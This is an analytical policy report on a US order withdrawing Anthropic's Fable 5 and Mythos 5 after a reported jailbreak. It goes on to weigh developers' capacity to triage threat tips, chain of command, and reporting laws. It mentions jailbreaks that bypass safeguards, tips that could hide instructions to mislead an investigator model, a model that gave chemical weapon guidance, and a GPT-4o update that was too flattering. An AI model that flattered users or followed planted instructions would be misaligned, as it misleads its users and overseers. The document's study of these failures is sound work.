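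The suspicion about China has the least support. Albergotti (2026), citing one unnamed source, reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak and the order.

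The group may have been SK Telecom, in which case Anthropic had already dealt with the problem before the order. Officials may still have held the episode against the company. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* relays a Washington Post account that Anthropic had added organisations to the access list without promptly telling the authorities, who found the Korean operator while checking the additions. According to that account, the order resulted from a loss of trust in Anthropic's management, which would explain why a narrow technical finding led to such a broad response.

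Amazon's warning was credible by the usual tests. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet, and CNAS understood that researchers at several other companies had also got past the safeguards. But this evidence only supports what Anthropic admits, that the safeguards could be bypassed. The dispute is over how much an attacker could have done with the weakness, and the government has published nothing about that.

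### What security teams lost

By 16 June more than 125 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to Fortune (2026). They included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They also argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, since other leading models had the same problem, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

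Losing Fable 5 probably did only modest harm to defenders. The model already passed many security questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed available, and the error message Willison received directed him to it. Fable 5 had also been public for less than four days. The British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been using it, but they can hardly have come to depend on it in that time. Withdrawing a model after a year would do far more damage, because customers would have built systems around it.

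The Mythos customers lost more, because they had no equivalent. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that many of them were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She thinks defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers make full use of such models, and that the order shortened it. Approved US organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners on 30 June. All this evidence is testimony, much of it from people who wanted the tool back, and it includes no count of the flaws that went unrepaired.

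Obeying the order exactly as written would also have caused harm. Gloster pointed out that security companies depend on engineers from many countries, so a ban on foreign nationals would split their teams and push some people into unmonitored workarounds.

### What the new filter blocks

Anthropic's stricter filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. At launch, before the new filter, blocked requests went to the older model in under 5% of sessions, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic did not give a new figure when it brought the model back.

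Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* provides the best public measure of the loss from a cut-off. It compares the share of tasks the model completed on its first attempt before and after the withdrawal.

| Tasks | At launch | With the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| All software tasks | About 65% | 54.8% |
| Connecting software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Finding faults from a running system's data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
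| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the loss is in diagnosing faults, probably because looking for a bug resembles looking for a security hole. Office work is unaffected. Even with the filter, the model completes more of the software tasks than Opus 4.8, which completes 45.3%.

These scores also allow a rough comparison between the withdrawal and the filter. A programmer who had to fall back on Opus 4.8 lost about 20 percentage points for 18 days. With the filter, the same programmer loses about 10 points while it stays in place, so after about five weeks the total loss will be greater than during the withdrawal. This assumes that Anthropic does not improve the filter, although it has promised to, and one benchmark is a crude guide to anyone's work. Still, a company that counts only the days of an outage will miss much of the incident's effect on its users.

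### Allies, investors and other developers

Foreign politicians noticed that Washington could switch off a tool their countries used. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control, Nolan reports. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the administration had insisted in a memorandum a week earlier that no company should be able to disable an AI system that US national security staff depend on, yet it then made Anthropic do that to allied governments.

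These statements come from politicians, several of whom already wanted their countries to rely less on American technology, and they do not show how many foreign customers left. But the damage may outlast the order, because customers whose access has returned now know they can lose it in an evening. Lost trust is hard to restore, which weakens the case for restricting first.

The lasting harm to Anthropic's finances looks small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) hardly changed its central estimates after the order. It lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and its pessimistic valuation from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the order, that valuation recovered to about $720 billion, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November.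 These are one forecaster's estimates, but much of Anthropic's business runs on models that the order did not cover. Anthropic nevertheless warned in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again and seriously harm its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

The restrictions also spread to a competitor, OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. One legal expert told Bloomberg Government that developers might stop volunteering their models for government testing if testing could lead to a sudden ban. People close to Anthropic say it had done what the government wanted. One told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, while another told Axios only that officials had known about the release and not objected.

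So far Anthropic has responded by cooperating more. It has promised the government early access to future models and prompt reports of serious misuse, but it made these promises while it needed the order lifted. Developers who have not yet shared anything may instead decide against sharing.

### A weakness without a plot

The Friday email named a group, a target and a weekend, but neither warning behind the order named a planned attack. Amazon reported a weakness that somebody might exploit, and the suspicion about China concerned access that somebody might already have. Unlike a threat tied to one weekend, a weakness lasts until someone repairs it. Withdrawing the model prevents harm only while the model is down, so it is worth doing mainly to gain time for the repair.

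At the earlier invented price of $50 million for a weekend, the 18-day withdrawal would have cost $450 million. Suppose an attacker who exploited the weakness in that time could have done $10 billion of harm, and the withdrawal would have averted half of it. By the threshold formula, the withdrawal was then worth imposing if the chance of such an attack was above 9%. If attackers could get nearly the same help from other models, so that the withdrawal averted only 5% of the harm, the chance would have had to be above 90%. Anthropic's tests suggest the second case is closer to the truth for the technique Amazon found.

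The government could reply that those tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had found. If a slightly different approach would have unlocked the rest of Mythos's abilities, no weaker model could have matched the result. Sacks's point about the safeguards has some force, because one hole is a reason to look for others. CNAS recommends that the government reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on models across the industry, which would address this question directly. Anthropic says that nobody has found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards across a wide range of tasks, after thousands of hours of testing before release. That makes a larger hole less likely, though the testers evidently missed the one Amazon found.

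### The three positions on 12 June

People who favour restricting first can defend a pause on Friday afternoon because the source was credible, the possible harm was large, and Anthropic could have restored a three-day-old product quickly. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi says the order was foolish and the jailbreak was not real, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. He thinks officials who declare an emergency deserve some deference at first and have to justify themselves afterwards.

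But a pause needs an end date, and the government gave none. Its officials disagreed about what would end the restriction. Sacks said the administration wanted Fable 5 back once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Another official said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Anthropic had good reason to fear that a pause of a few hours would last much longer. A request to withdraw the model for 24 hours, with a promise to review the evidence together, would have been harder to refuse.

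Verifying the warning first would have taken less time than the crisis did. By the evening of the order, Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was Amazon's and compared the results with other models. But Anthropic was judging its own product less than two weeks after filing to sell shares, so it had an obvious interest in finding the flaw minor. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, also read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She is a more independent judge than the company, but Anthropic gave her the report and she signed the open letter. CAISI could have provided a more independent check, and if it did one before the order, the government should have shown Anthropic the result. The two sides would still have needed something like the severity scale that Anthropic began drafting afterwards.

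Anthropic could also have checked whether anyone had used the technique. It keeps all Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and on 12 June it had less than four days of them to search. Finding no other use would have weakened the case for an emergency, and finding some would have given it specific accounts to suspend. Anthropic did not mention such a search in either of its June statements.

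The strongest case is for a graded response, and several narrower measures were available on 12 June. Anthropic could have passed every request involving software security to Opus 4.8 while it repaired the filter. This would have inconvenienced programmers but left everyone else with Fable 5. For Mythos 5, it could have suspended the customers it had doubts about and rechecked the rest, since there were only about 200. The government and Anthropic eventually used much the same measures, but in reverse order. They first withdrew both models entirely, then restored Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and finally brought back Fable 5 with a stricter filter.

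On the public evidence, cutting off every Fable 5 user for 18 days was not justified, though a one-day pause could have been. Evidence that a Chinese military group was using Mythos would strengthen the case for suspending Mythos customers until Anthropic had found the group. It would do much less to justify taking Fable 5 from the public, because a group that had Mythos would not need to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

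### Why a partial order became a total one

The government formally restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to apply the restriction to them alone. To check nationality, it would have needed something like a passport from each user, and the company described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even business customers rarely tell a supplier their employees' nationalities. Collecting those documents from everyone in advance would be expensive, intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong, and create a tempting target for thieves.

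Two weeks later, the government found an easier way to divide users. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could apply that rule because it knew which organisations it had admitted. As a result, Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5, which was built to be safe for the public.

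The list of approved customers that O'Brien and colleagues recommend would also help with an order like this. Anthropic's Mythos customers already made up most of such a list, but the company had no agreement with the Commerce Department that they could stay connected in an emergency. With that agreement, vetted security teams might have kept Mythos 5 through the weekend of 12 June, although the public would still have lost Fable 5.

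## Whether people and authority can be ready within hours

A graded response depends on someone being able, even on a Friday evening, to search the company's records, suspend an account, call the hospitals and reach a manager authorized to go further. Each step requires a trained person, and several also require permission. A company that has both on a weekday morning may have neither at night, or may have only one analyst on duty when thirty warnings arrive.

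### Staff, supplies, space and systems

Hospitals face this problem whenever a train crash or an epidemic brings in more patients than they can normally treat. Emergency physicians divide surge capacity into four parts, which also apply fairly well to a developer's investigators.

| Part | In a hospital | In a developer's investigation team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Doctors and nurses, including those who come in from home | Investigators, and trained colleagues from other teams |
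| Supplies | Drugs, blood, ventilators | Account records, conversation logs, search tools |
| Space | Beds and operating theatres | A secure system for reading private conversations, with logins for the reserve |
| Systems | Chain of command, communications, transfer agreements | Authority to restrict access, decision rules, outside contacts |

The scarcest resource limits the response. A hospital with fifty spare ventilators and no nurses who can run them cannot ventilate anyone. Similarly, a developer that calls in ten colleagues on Friday night gains little if only four people have permission to open the logs. Supplies work differently in the two cases. A hospital uses up its drugs, whereas investigators can search the same log any number of times, but not one that the company deleted last month. The comparison with hospitals is weakest for space, because the company could create a hundred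 logins in a minute. But that would let a hundred people read its customers' conversations.

Hospital planners also distinguish three levels of strain. At conventional capacity, the usual staff treat patients in the usual way. At contingency capacity, the hospital improvises, for instance by using recovery rooms for intensive care, but patients get much the same care. At crisis capacity, care falls below the normal standard and doctors may have to ration it.

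At conventional capacity, a developer's regular team investigates every tip fully. At the contingency level, colleagues from other teams help and everyone writes shorter reports, but each tip still gets a search and a human decision. At the crisis level, staff investigate only tips with a serious target and a near deadline, suspend matching accounts after a quick look, and leave the rest for later. Innocent users have less protection at that level, so one named manager should declare and end it, and staff should afterwards review every suspension made under it.

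### Ninety tips behind

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has four investigators who can each close three tips a day, or 12 in total, and that ten tips arrive on an ordinary day. If 30 tips a day then arrive for five days, the team falls 18 further behind each day and has 90 unread tips by the fifth evening. Once arrivals return to ten a day, the team has time for only two old tips a day, so it needs 45 days to clear the backlog.

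If the team takes tips in order of arrival, a tip that arrives on the fifth evening waits more than a week. The Friday email gives the company at most two days.

| Extra trained people | Tips closed per day | Unread after five days | Days to clear them if the extra people then leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 90 | 45 |
| Four, from the first day | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Eight, from the third day | 12, then 36 | 18 | 9 |
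| Eight, from the first day | 36 | 0 | 0 |

Six extra people would be just enough to handle the 30 arrivals, and eight would leave some room for illness and slow newcomers. Eight who start on the third day would get more done than four who start at once, but tips with a weekend deadline would still go unread.

Sorting tips by urgency makes a backlog less dangerous. The four investigators can check 12 tips a day, so urgent tips have to wait overnight only if more than 12 of the 30 are urgent. But sorting 30 tips at ten minutes each takes five hours, most of one investigator's day. Sorting also works only if the tips contain enough detail to show which are urgent, and many CyberTipline reports lack that detail.

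### Why tips come in clusters

Even if tips arrived independently of one another, a team that can handle 12 a day would receive more than that on about one day in five. But chance alone would produce a day with 30 only about once in 11,000 years, so 30 tips in one day almost certainly have a common cause.

Warnings often cluster because many people pass on a single story, as with the hospital rumour of March 2025. Publicity about an attack also prompts both hoaxers and frightened people to write in. Hoaxes can come in waves too, as they did against India's airlines. A newly discovered flaw lets many attackers strike at once, and the release of a new model prompts many researchers to test it in the same week. The company can also cause a cluster itself, because after missing a threat it will probably lower its threshold and send its investigators more cases just when the police, journalists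 and lawyers want their time.

When many tips have a common cause, the work is sometimes easier, because one investigator can close thirty copies of a rumour in an hour. A common cause also makes it harder to borrow help. After a train crash, a hospital can send patients to the next town, but in a pandemic the next town's hospital is full as well. If publicity sends tips to every AI developer in the same week, none of them will have investigators to lend.

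### A warning within the hour

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has shown how quickly a public body can act on outside tips. Ransomware gangs break into a network and later encrypt or steal files to extort money. Romans explains in *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic* that they often spend hours or days inside before they do any damage. Security researchers, internet infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies tell CISA when they see signs of such an intrusion. The agency's field staff then contact the victim and explain how to remove the intruders. If the victim is abroad, CISA goes through that country's computer emergency team.

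Romans, then a CISA official, counted just over 60 notices when he announced the scheme in 2023. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA sent more than 1,200 that year and more than 2,100 in 2024, or about eight every working day. By August 2025 the total had reached 4,300.

David Stern, who ran the scheme, described its speed on a livestream that month. According to DeGrazia's *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, CISA can warn a victim in less than an hour and sends most notices on the day the tip arrives. Intruders can take control of a whole network within eight or nine minutes, so even a warning within an hour comes too late to keep them out. But it usually comes early enough to remove them before they encrypt anything.

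CISA credits the notices with preventing encryption at 154 or more healthcare organisations in 2023. Stern says the agency estimates that the scheme has saved victims more than $9 billion, or about $2 million per notice. In some of the 154 cases, the gang might have given up or failed anyway, and the $9 billion is CISA's own estimate of losses that never happened. But a notice costs so little to send that the scheme would be worthwhile even if it saved only a hundredth as much.

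CISA has an easier task than the company with the Friday email. Its informants have usually seen technical traces of a gang in a particular network, and the victim can check its own network for them. A mistaken notice wastes perhaps an afternoon of the recipient's time, and nobody loses access to anything. The scheme is therefore a good model for warning the hospitals but a weaker one for suspending accounts. Some organisations think CISA's call is a scam, and a developer would have the same problem. CISA keeps its informants willing to help by respecting their limits on sharing and telling them, without naming the victim, what came of their tips.

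The scheme depended heavily on one man. Cybersecurity Dive, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Stern resigned on 19 December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security told him to take a job in Boston with the federal disaster agency or leave. It described him as the only CISA employee sending the notices, which is hard to reconcile with Romans's account of field staff across the country, unless Stern received the tips and field staff followed them up, or the arrangement changed after 2023.

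CISA said the scheme "has not stopped", and one person said the agency was preparing several employees to take over from Stern. Others said his relationships with informants would not pass to a successor, and the private groups supplying most of the tips were reconsidering how they dealt with the agency.

How well the scheme has recovered is unclear. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) describes the agency as still recovering from major workforce cuts in October 2026. CISA does have people on duty at all hours. Its operations centre triaged more than 30,000 incidents in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review*, but the highlights listed there include no figure for ransomware notices. The published totals imply that CISA sent only about 1,000 notices in roughly the first seven months of 2025,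 so the pace had probably slowed before Stern left.

A developer can easily make the same mistake. If only one employee knows whom to call at the hospitals' security bodies and at rival companies, the company loses those contacts when that person resigns or while they are on holiday. At least two people should know each contact.

### What AI developers have promised

Most developers' published safety policies plan for a model that gains dangerous abilities before its safeguards are ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve policies and found that nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment in that situation and eight for halting its development. A tip that someone is about to misuse a model with acceptable safeguards would not meet those conditions.

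xAI (2026), which makes the Grok models, comes closer in a framework that took effect on 30 June. If the company determines that its systems are being used in a critical incident or imminent threat, it "may take steps" to isolate and revoke the accounts involved. If it determines that leaving a system running would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk, it may shut the system down until it has developed a more targeted response. It also assigns "risk owners" to watch for threats, which may come from its own monitoring, employees, users, other companies or public comments on X.

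That graded response has two steps, but both require a determination that the analyst with an unverified email cannot yet make. xAI could add a step for cases still under investigation, such as a suspension that expires the next day.

Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A tip about a planned attack might not arrive through those channels, so the company would need someone watching the others too. Anthropic also said that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. This shows that a large developer can find people inside the company, but Anthropic had weeks to do so and needed them to build filters, not investigate tips. In the backlog example, doubling the team on the first day cuts the unread tips from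 90 to 30. Doubling it a month later would leave the urgent ones unread until long after their deadlines.

OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai described their arrangements in a late-2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI said it had response leads, on-call staff across several functions and thresholds for escalating a case. It also said it could withdraw a model update worldwide, as it had when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one live drill in the past year. It said it could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, a quarter of the Friday group's weekend. Both accounts are self-reported, so they are weaker evidence than a drill that outsiders watched.

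Outsiders also need somewhere to send a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to join a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is open to anyone. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave got no acknowledgement when they tried the thumbs-down button.

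In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave test models themselves and want better terms for people who do, so they are not neutral. The email predates xAI's June framework, which promises to investigate threats that third parties report. Even so, if a specialist with screenshots could not reach a person, ordinary informants such as a frightened former girlfriend or an anonymous sender probably could not either.

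### Who decides, and by when

Most published plans are weakest on the chain of command. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers on their procedures for escalating a problem. NVIDIA did best, with 75%, because it commits to regular safety drills. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. The paper also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and eight of the twelve scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

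Those scores measure what companies publish. Google has run large online services for decades and certainly has engineers on call, whatever its AI framework leaves out. But customers, hospitals and police officers who have to rely on the plan can see only the published version.

xAI scored 50% for escalation because it described its responses in more detail than most, but lost marks because it left itself free to skip each step. It still says "may" throughout the June framework. The word has a reasonable defence, since a company that promised to shut a model down after every credible warning would give hoaxers a switch. A company can keep its freedom over the outcome and still bind itself on the procedure. It could promise that a named officer will decide within an hour of a credible warning and record the reasons, without promising what the decision will be.

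For the Friday email, the company might divide the authority like this.

| Measure | Who may order it at night | When it lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the records of matching accounts | Any investigator | After 90 days |
| Suspend up to 20 matching accounts | The analyst on duty, alone | Noon the next day |
| Tighten filters on one kind of request | The duty manager | Monday morning |
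| Withdraw the model from all users | The duty executive | After six hours |

The limit of 20 accounts matters because a tip might name a large company whose staff have thousands of accounts, and suspending them all would cost far more than $20,000.

The last row fails if the duty executive is asleep. If one executive answers the phone nine times in ten, adding an equally reliable deputy raises the chance of reaching someone to 99%, and a second deputy raises it to 99.9%. These figures hold only if the three miss calls independently, so they should not be on the same flight or rely on the same phone system.

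Delegating authority also gives attackers a new target. DeGrazia reports that criminals already impersonate IT staff to break into networks, and someone could similarly ring the analyst at midnight, claim to be the chief executive and order a shutdown. Staff should call back on a number they already have before carrying out a spoken order. The company should also log every suspension, because an employee could use the power against a personal enemy.

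### The reserve, the contacts and the drill

Keeping one desk staffed at all hours takes about five investigators, because a week has 168 hours and each person works 40 of them, less holidays. A smaller team can put one person on call at home each night, with software that wakes them when a message contains words such as "attack" and "tonight".

To bring in eight extra people on a given evening, the company needs a reserve list much longer than eight names. If each person on the list has a 60% chance of being free and reachable, a list of 14 would provide about eight people on average, but eight or more only 69% of the time. A list of 17 raises that chance to 91%. The list should consist of people who already do related work, such as security engineers and policy staff, and they need to practice on past cases before they are called in. The company can prepare their logins in advance, activate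 them only when the duty manager calls in the reserve, and deactivate them afterwards.

The contact list should include the police, other developers, the hospitals' security bodies and the largest customers, with a night number for each. Staff should ring every number a few times a year, since people change jobs. The calls also help with the problem CISA met, because a hospital that already knows the analyst is less likely to mistake a warning for a scam. DeGrazia relays Stern's advice that organisations keep the contact details for their internet addresses up to date and publish a small file on their websites listing whom to tell about security problems, and AI developers could do both.

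Investigators also need records that go back far enough. Anthropic's 30 days of Fable 5 conversations would cover a plot that began last week, but not the start of one that began months ago. Keeping everything for a year would help investigators but expose far more private conversation to theft or to curious staff. A company might keep account records and a short note of each flag for a year, and full conversations for a month unless an investigator has preserved them.

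Only a drill shows whether these arrangements work at ten on a Friday night. The company could send a fictitious tip naming a test account to its public reporting address, without telling the team. Managers would then time how long it took somebody to read the tip, suspend the account and reach the duty executive. They should also time the restoration, since a team that suspends an account within ten minutes may still take a week to restore it. Some drills should send thirty tips at once, because a team that can handle one may fail with thirty. Police and hospitals should take part only if they know beforehand, so that the company doesn't send them a false alarm.

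Critical customers need their own drill. The list of approved users protects them when the company cuts off everyone else, but not when it has to withdraw the model. Fable 5's users could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8 because Anthropic was still running it. A hospital's security team could spend one working day each year on the older model and note what stops working. If it cannot do an essential task, the hospital should arrange another supplier for that task before an emergency.

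### What idle people cost

Keeping eight full-time investigators waiting for a surge would cost about $2.4 million a year at $300,000 each. A trained reserve of 17 people would cost about $400,000 a year, which covers five days of training each at $1,200 a day and $300,000 for the nightly rota. All these figures are invented, but a full-time reserve would cost several times as much as a trained one at almost any salary.

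Whether either reserve is worth the money depends on how often it would save a true tip from going unread. If a timely suspension averts half of a $100 million attack, the full-time reserve pays for itself by saving one true tip every 21 years, and the trained reserve by saving one every 125 years. Assuming one surge like the one above each year, if 1 tip in 10,000 is true, the 90 unread tips would include a true one about once in 111 years. The trained reserve would then just pay for itself, and the full-time one would not. If 1 tip in 100 is true, the unread tips would include a true one in most years, and both reserves would easily pay for themselves. A developer that records how its tips turn out can therefore also learn how large a reserve to keep.

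In a disaster, hospitals postpone planned operations and send some patients home early, which frees beds and staff within hours, so they rarely keep wards empty in reserve. A developer can free staff just as quickly if its extra investigators spend ordinary weeks on work that can wait, such as re-reading closed cases or searching for banned users who have returned. Managers may come to depend on this work and resist stopping it, so the duty manager should have the authority to stop it without asking them.

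Experts seem to consider such preparation cost-effective. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research which projects would do most for AI security. Response plans and playbooks for security incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten projects ranked most important. The ranking covers attacks that use AI systems as well as attacks on them, so it supports planning in general more than a reserve of investigators.

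Unlike hospitals, AI developers can also add surge capacity by running more copies of their own models. If a model searched the logs and drafted each report, so that an investigator closed eight tips a day instead of three, the team of four would close 32 a day and could handle the surge without any reserve. But whoever writes a tip can hide instructions in it to mislead the model, so a person should read the original before suspending anyone. The company may also have to withdraw the model its investigators are using. If it shuts that model down for users on Friday night, it should keep a separate copy running for the investigators.

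## Who should be told, and who may order access cut

By late Friday night, the company may have an investigator at work and an executive on the phone. They can't arrest anyone, and they don't know whether an intelligence agency has already heard of the group. They have to decide whom to tell outside the company. Meanwhile, lawmakers are deciding whether to require companies to report such warnings, and whether an official may order a company to cut off access.

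### What a company may tell the police

The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that carry or store people's messages from giving them to the government without a warrant or other legal process. Under an exception in section 2702(b)(8) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2010), a provider may disclose messages to "a governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. FindLaw's more recent copy has the same wording. A matching clause covers customer records, such as names and addresses.

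The provider can act on an unconfirmed warning, but it must honestly believe that someone is in danger of death or physical injury. An attack on hospital networks could qualify, because patients may die when records and equipment fail, but fraud could not, even if it ruined many people. The provider may hand over only the messages that relate to the emergency.

The company can forward the Friday email to the police and the hospitals at once without using the exception, because the email was addressed to the company. The exception matters if a search then finds the group's conversations. Under it, the company could show them to the police but not to the hospitals. The Act also lets a provider share customer records, as distinct from messages, with anyone outside government, so the company could still give the hospitals the group's internet addresses to block. Other privacy laws and the company's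 promises to its users may limit this.

In practice, the judgement can rest on very little. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, a detective investigating an alleged arson asked the phone company Verizon for information about a suspect. An employee decided that the case met Verizon's guidelines and sent the detective a form asking whether the request might involve danger of death or serious injury, which he filled in and returned. According to the suspect, who later sued, the detective testified that he had wanted to know where the suspect had been that day, not where he was at that moment. That sounds more like investigating a past crime than responding to an emergency.

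### From permission to duty

The emergency rule allows a company to report a threat but does not require it to. Van Dort (2026) explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that no US law requires providers to report credible threats of violence, and that Canada's privacy law also permits disclosure in an emergency without requiring it. OpenAI therefore broke no Canadian law by not reporting the Tumbler Ridge user in 2025, and would have broken no US law if she had lived in the United States.

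In 1976, California's supreme court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they find, or by the standards of their profession should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger to that person. That can mean warning the intended victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The case began in 1969, when a student at Berkeley told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom he did not name but who was easy to identify. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. After the ruling, the state legislature limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

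After Tumbler Ridge, a health ethics researcher wrote in The Tyee (2026) that people confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, and that OpenAI had made "a clinical-style risk assessment it was never equipped to make". The comparison gives some support for holding developers to a duty like a therapist's, since users may confess the same things to a chatbot. But a developer has not examined the user, may not know the user's real name, and has hundreds of millions of users instead of a few dozen. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may show whether a court would impose such a duty anyway.

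The Tarasoff case also shows that telling the police may not be enough. If a warning names a person or a hospital, somebody has to warn them, and the company should ask the police who will do it.

Some laws already impose a duty to report. The law behind the CyberTipline carries fines of up to $850,000 for the largest providers if they fail to report abuse material, but does not require them to search for it. Van Dort adds that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to promptly tell the authorities about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. That is close to a duty to pass on warnings, but it was designed for platforms that host users' posts and may not cover private conversations with a chatbot.

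### Incident reports

Newer laws for AI developers set short deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these deadlines with Chinese practice.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January | A critical safety incident | 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days |
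| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, longer for other harms |

The Friday email would not trigger any of these reporting rules, because nothing has happened yet. California's 24-hour rule applies to an imminent risk only if it comes from an incident that has already begun. The state's definition of an incident covers harm from a catastrophe the model helped to cause, injury from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It does not cover people planning to misuse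 a model that works normally. If the group crippled hospitals and the model had played a part, the EU code would give the company two days to report it.

Lawmakers could extend these laws to tips that name a target and a date, much as airlines must report bomb threats. A state office would then learn of threats before any harm occurred, but it would also receive hoaxes.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

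Canada has come closest to writing rules for warnings. *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced in the House of Commons on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when operators of social media, large chatbots and other regulated services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The risk would not have to be imminent, which OpenAI's policy required in 2025, so the Tumbler Ridge conversations might well have qualified.

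But a guideline is only advice, and the bill's chapter on chatbots does not require companies to report violent threats. They would have to publish a safety plan that describes their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of notifications, so a company with no criteria could comply by saying it has none. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls this disclosure rule a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The Government of British Columbia (2026) goes further and calls for "clear, enforceable expectations" about identifying and reporting credible threats.

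Under the bill, if a user told a chatbot that they intended to kill someone, the chatbot would have to break off and direct them to a crisis service with human staff. This could reach distressed people whom no reviewer would refer, though someone with a settled plan would probably ignore it. Companies would not have to search conversations for threats. Social media companies would have to keep violent content for a year after taking it down, but the bill sets no such rule for chatbots, even though investigators may need chatbot records just as much.

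The guidelines cover content on the service, so the Friday email would fall outside them unless a search found conversations that supported it. The bill is also some way from becoming law. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), as of 5 December the committee studying it had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

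Another Canadian bill would make service providers keep more metadata, such as records of when and with whom people communicate, and lower the threshold for the police and intelligence agents to get it, in some cases without a warrant. The Commons has passed the bill, and in late November the Senate proposed amendments, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). More than 20 civil society groups have asked the prime minister to intervene. The extra records would help the police check a tip, but nearly all of them would concern people who haven't been accused of anything.

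### The objection to mass reporting

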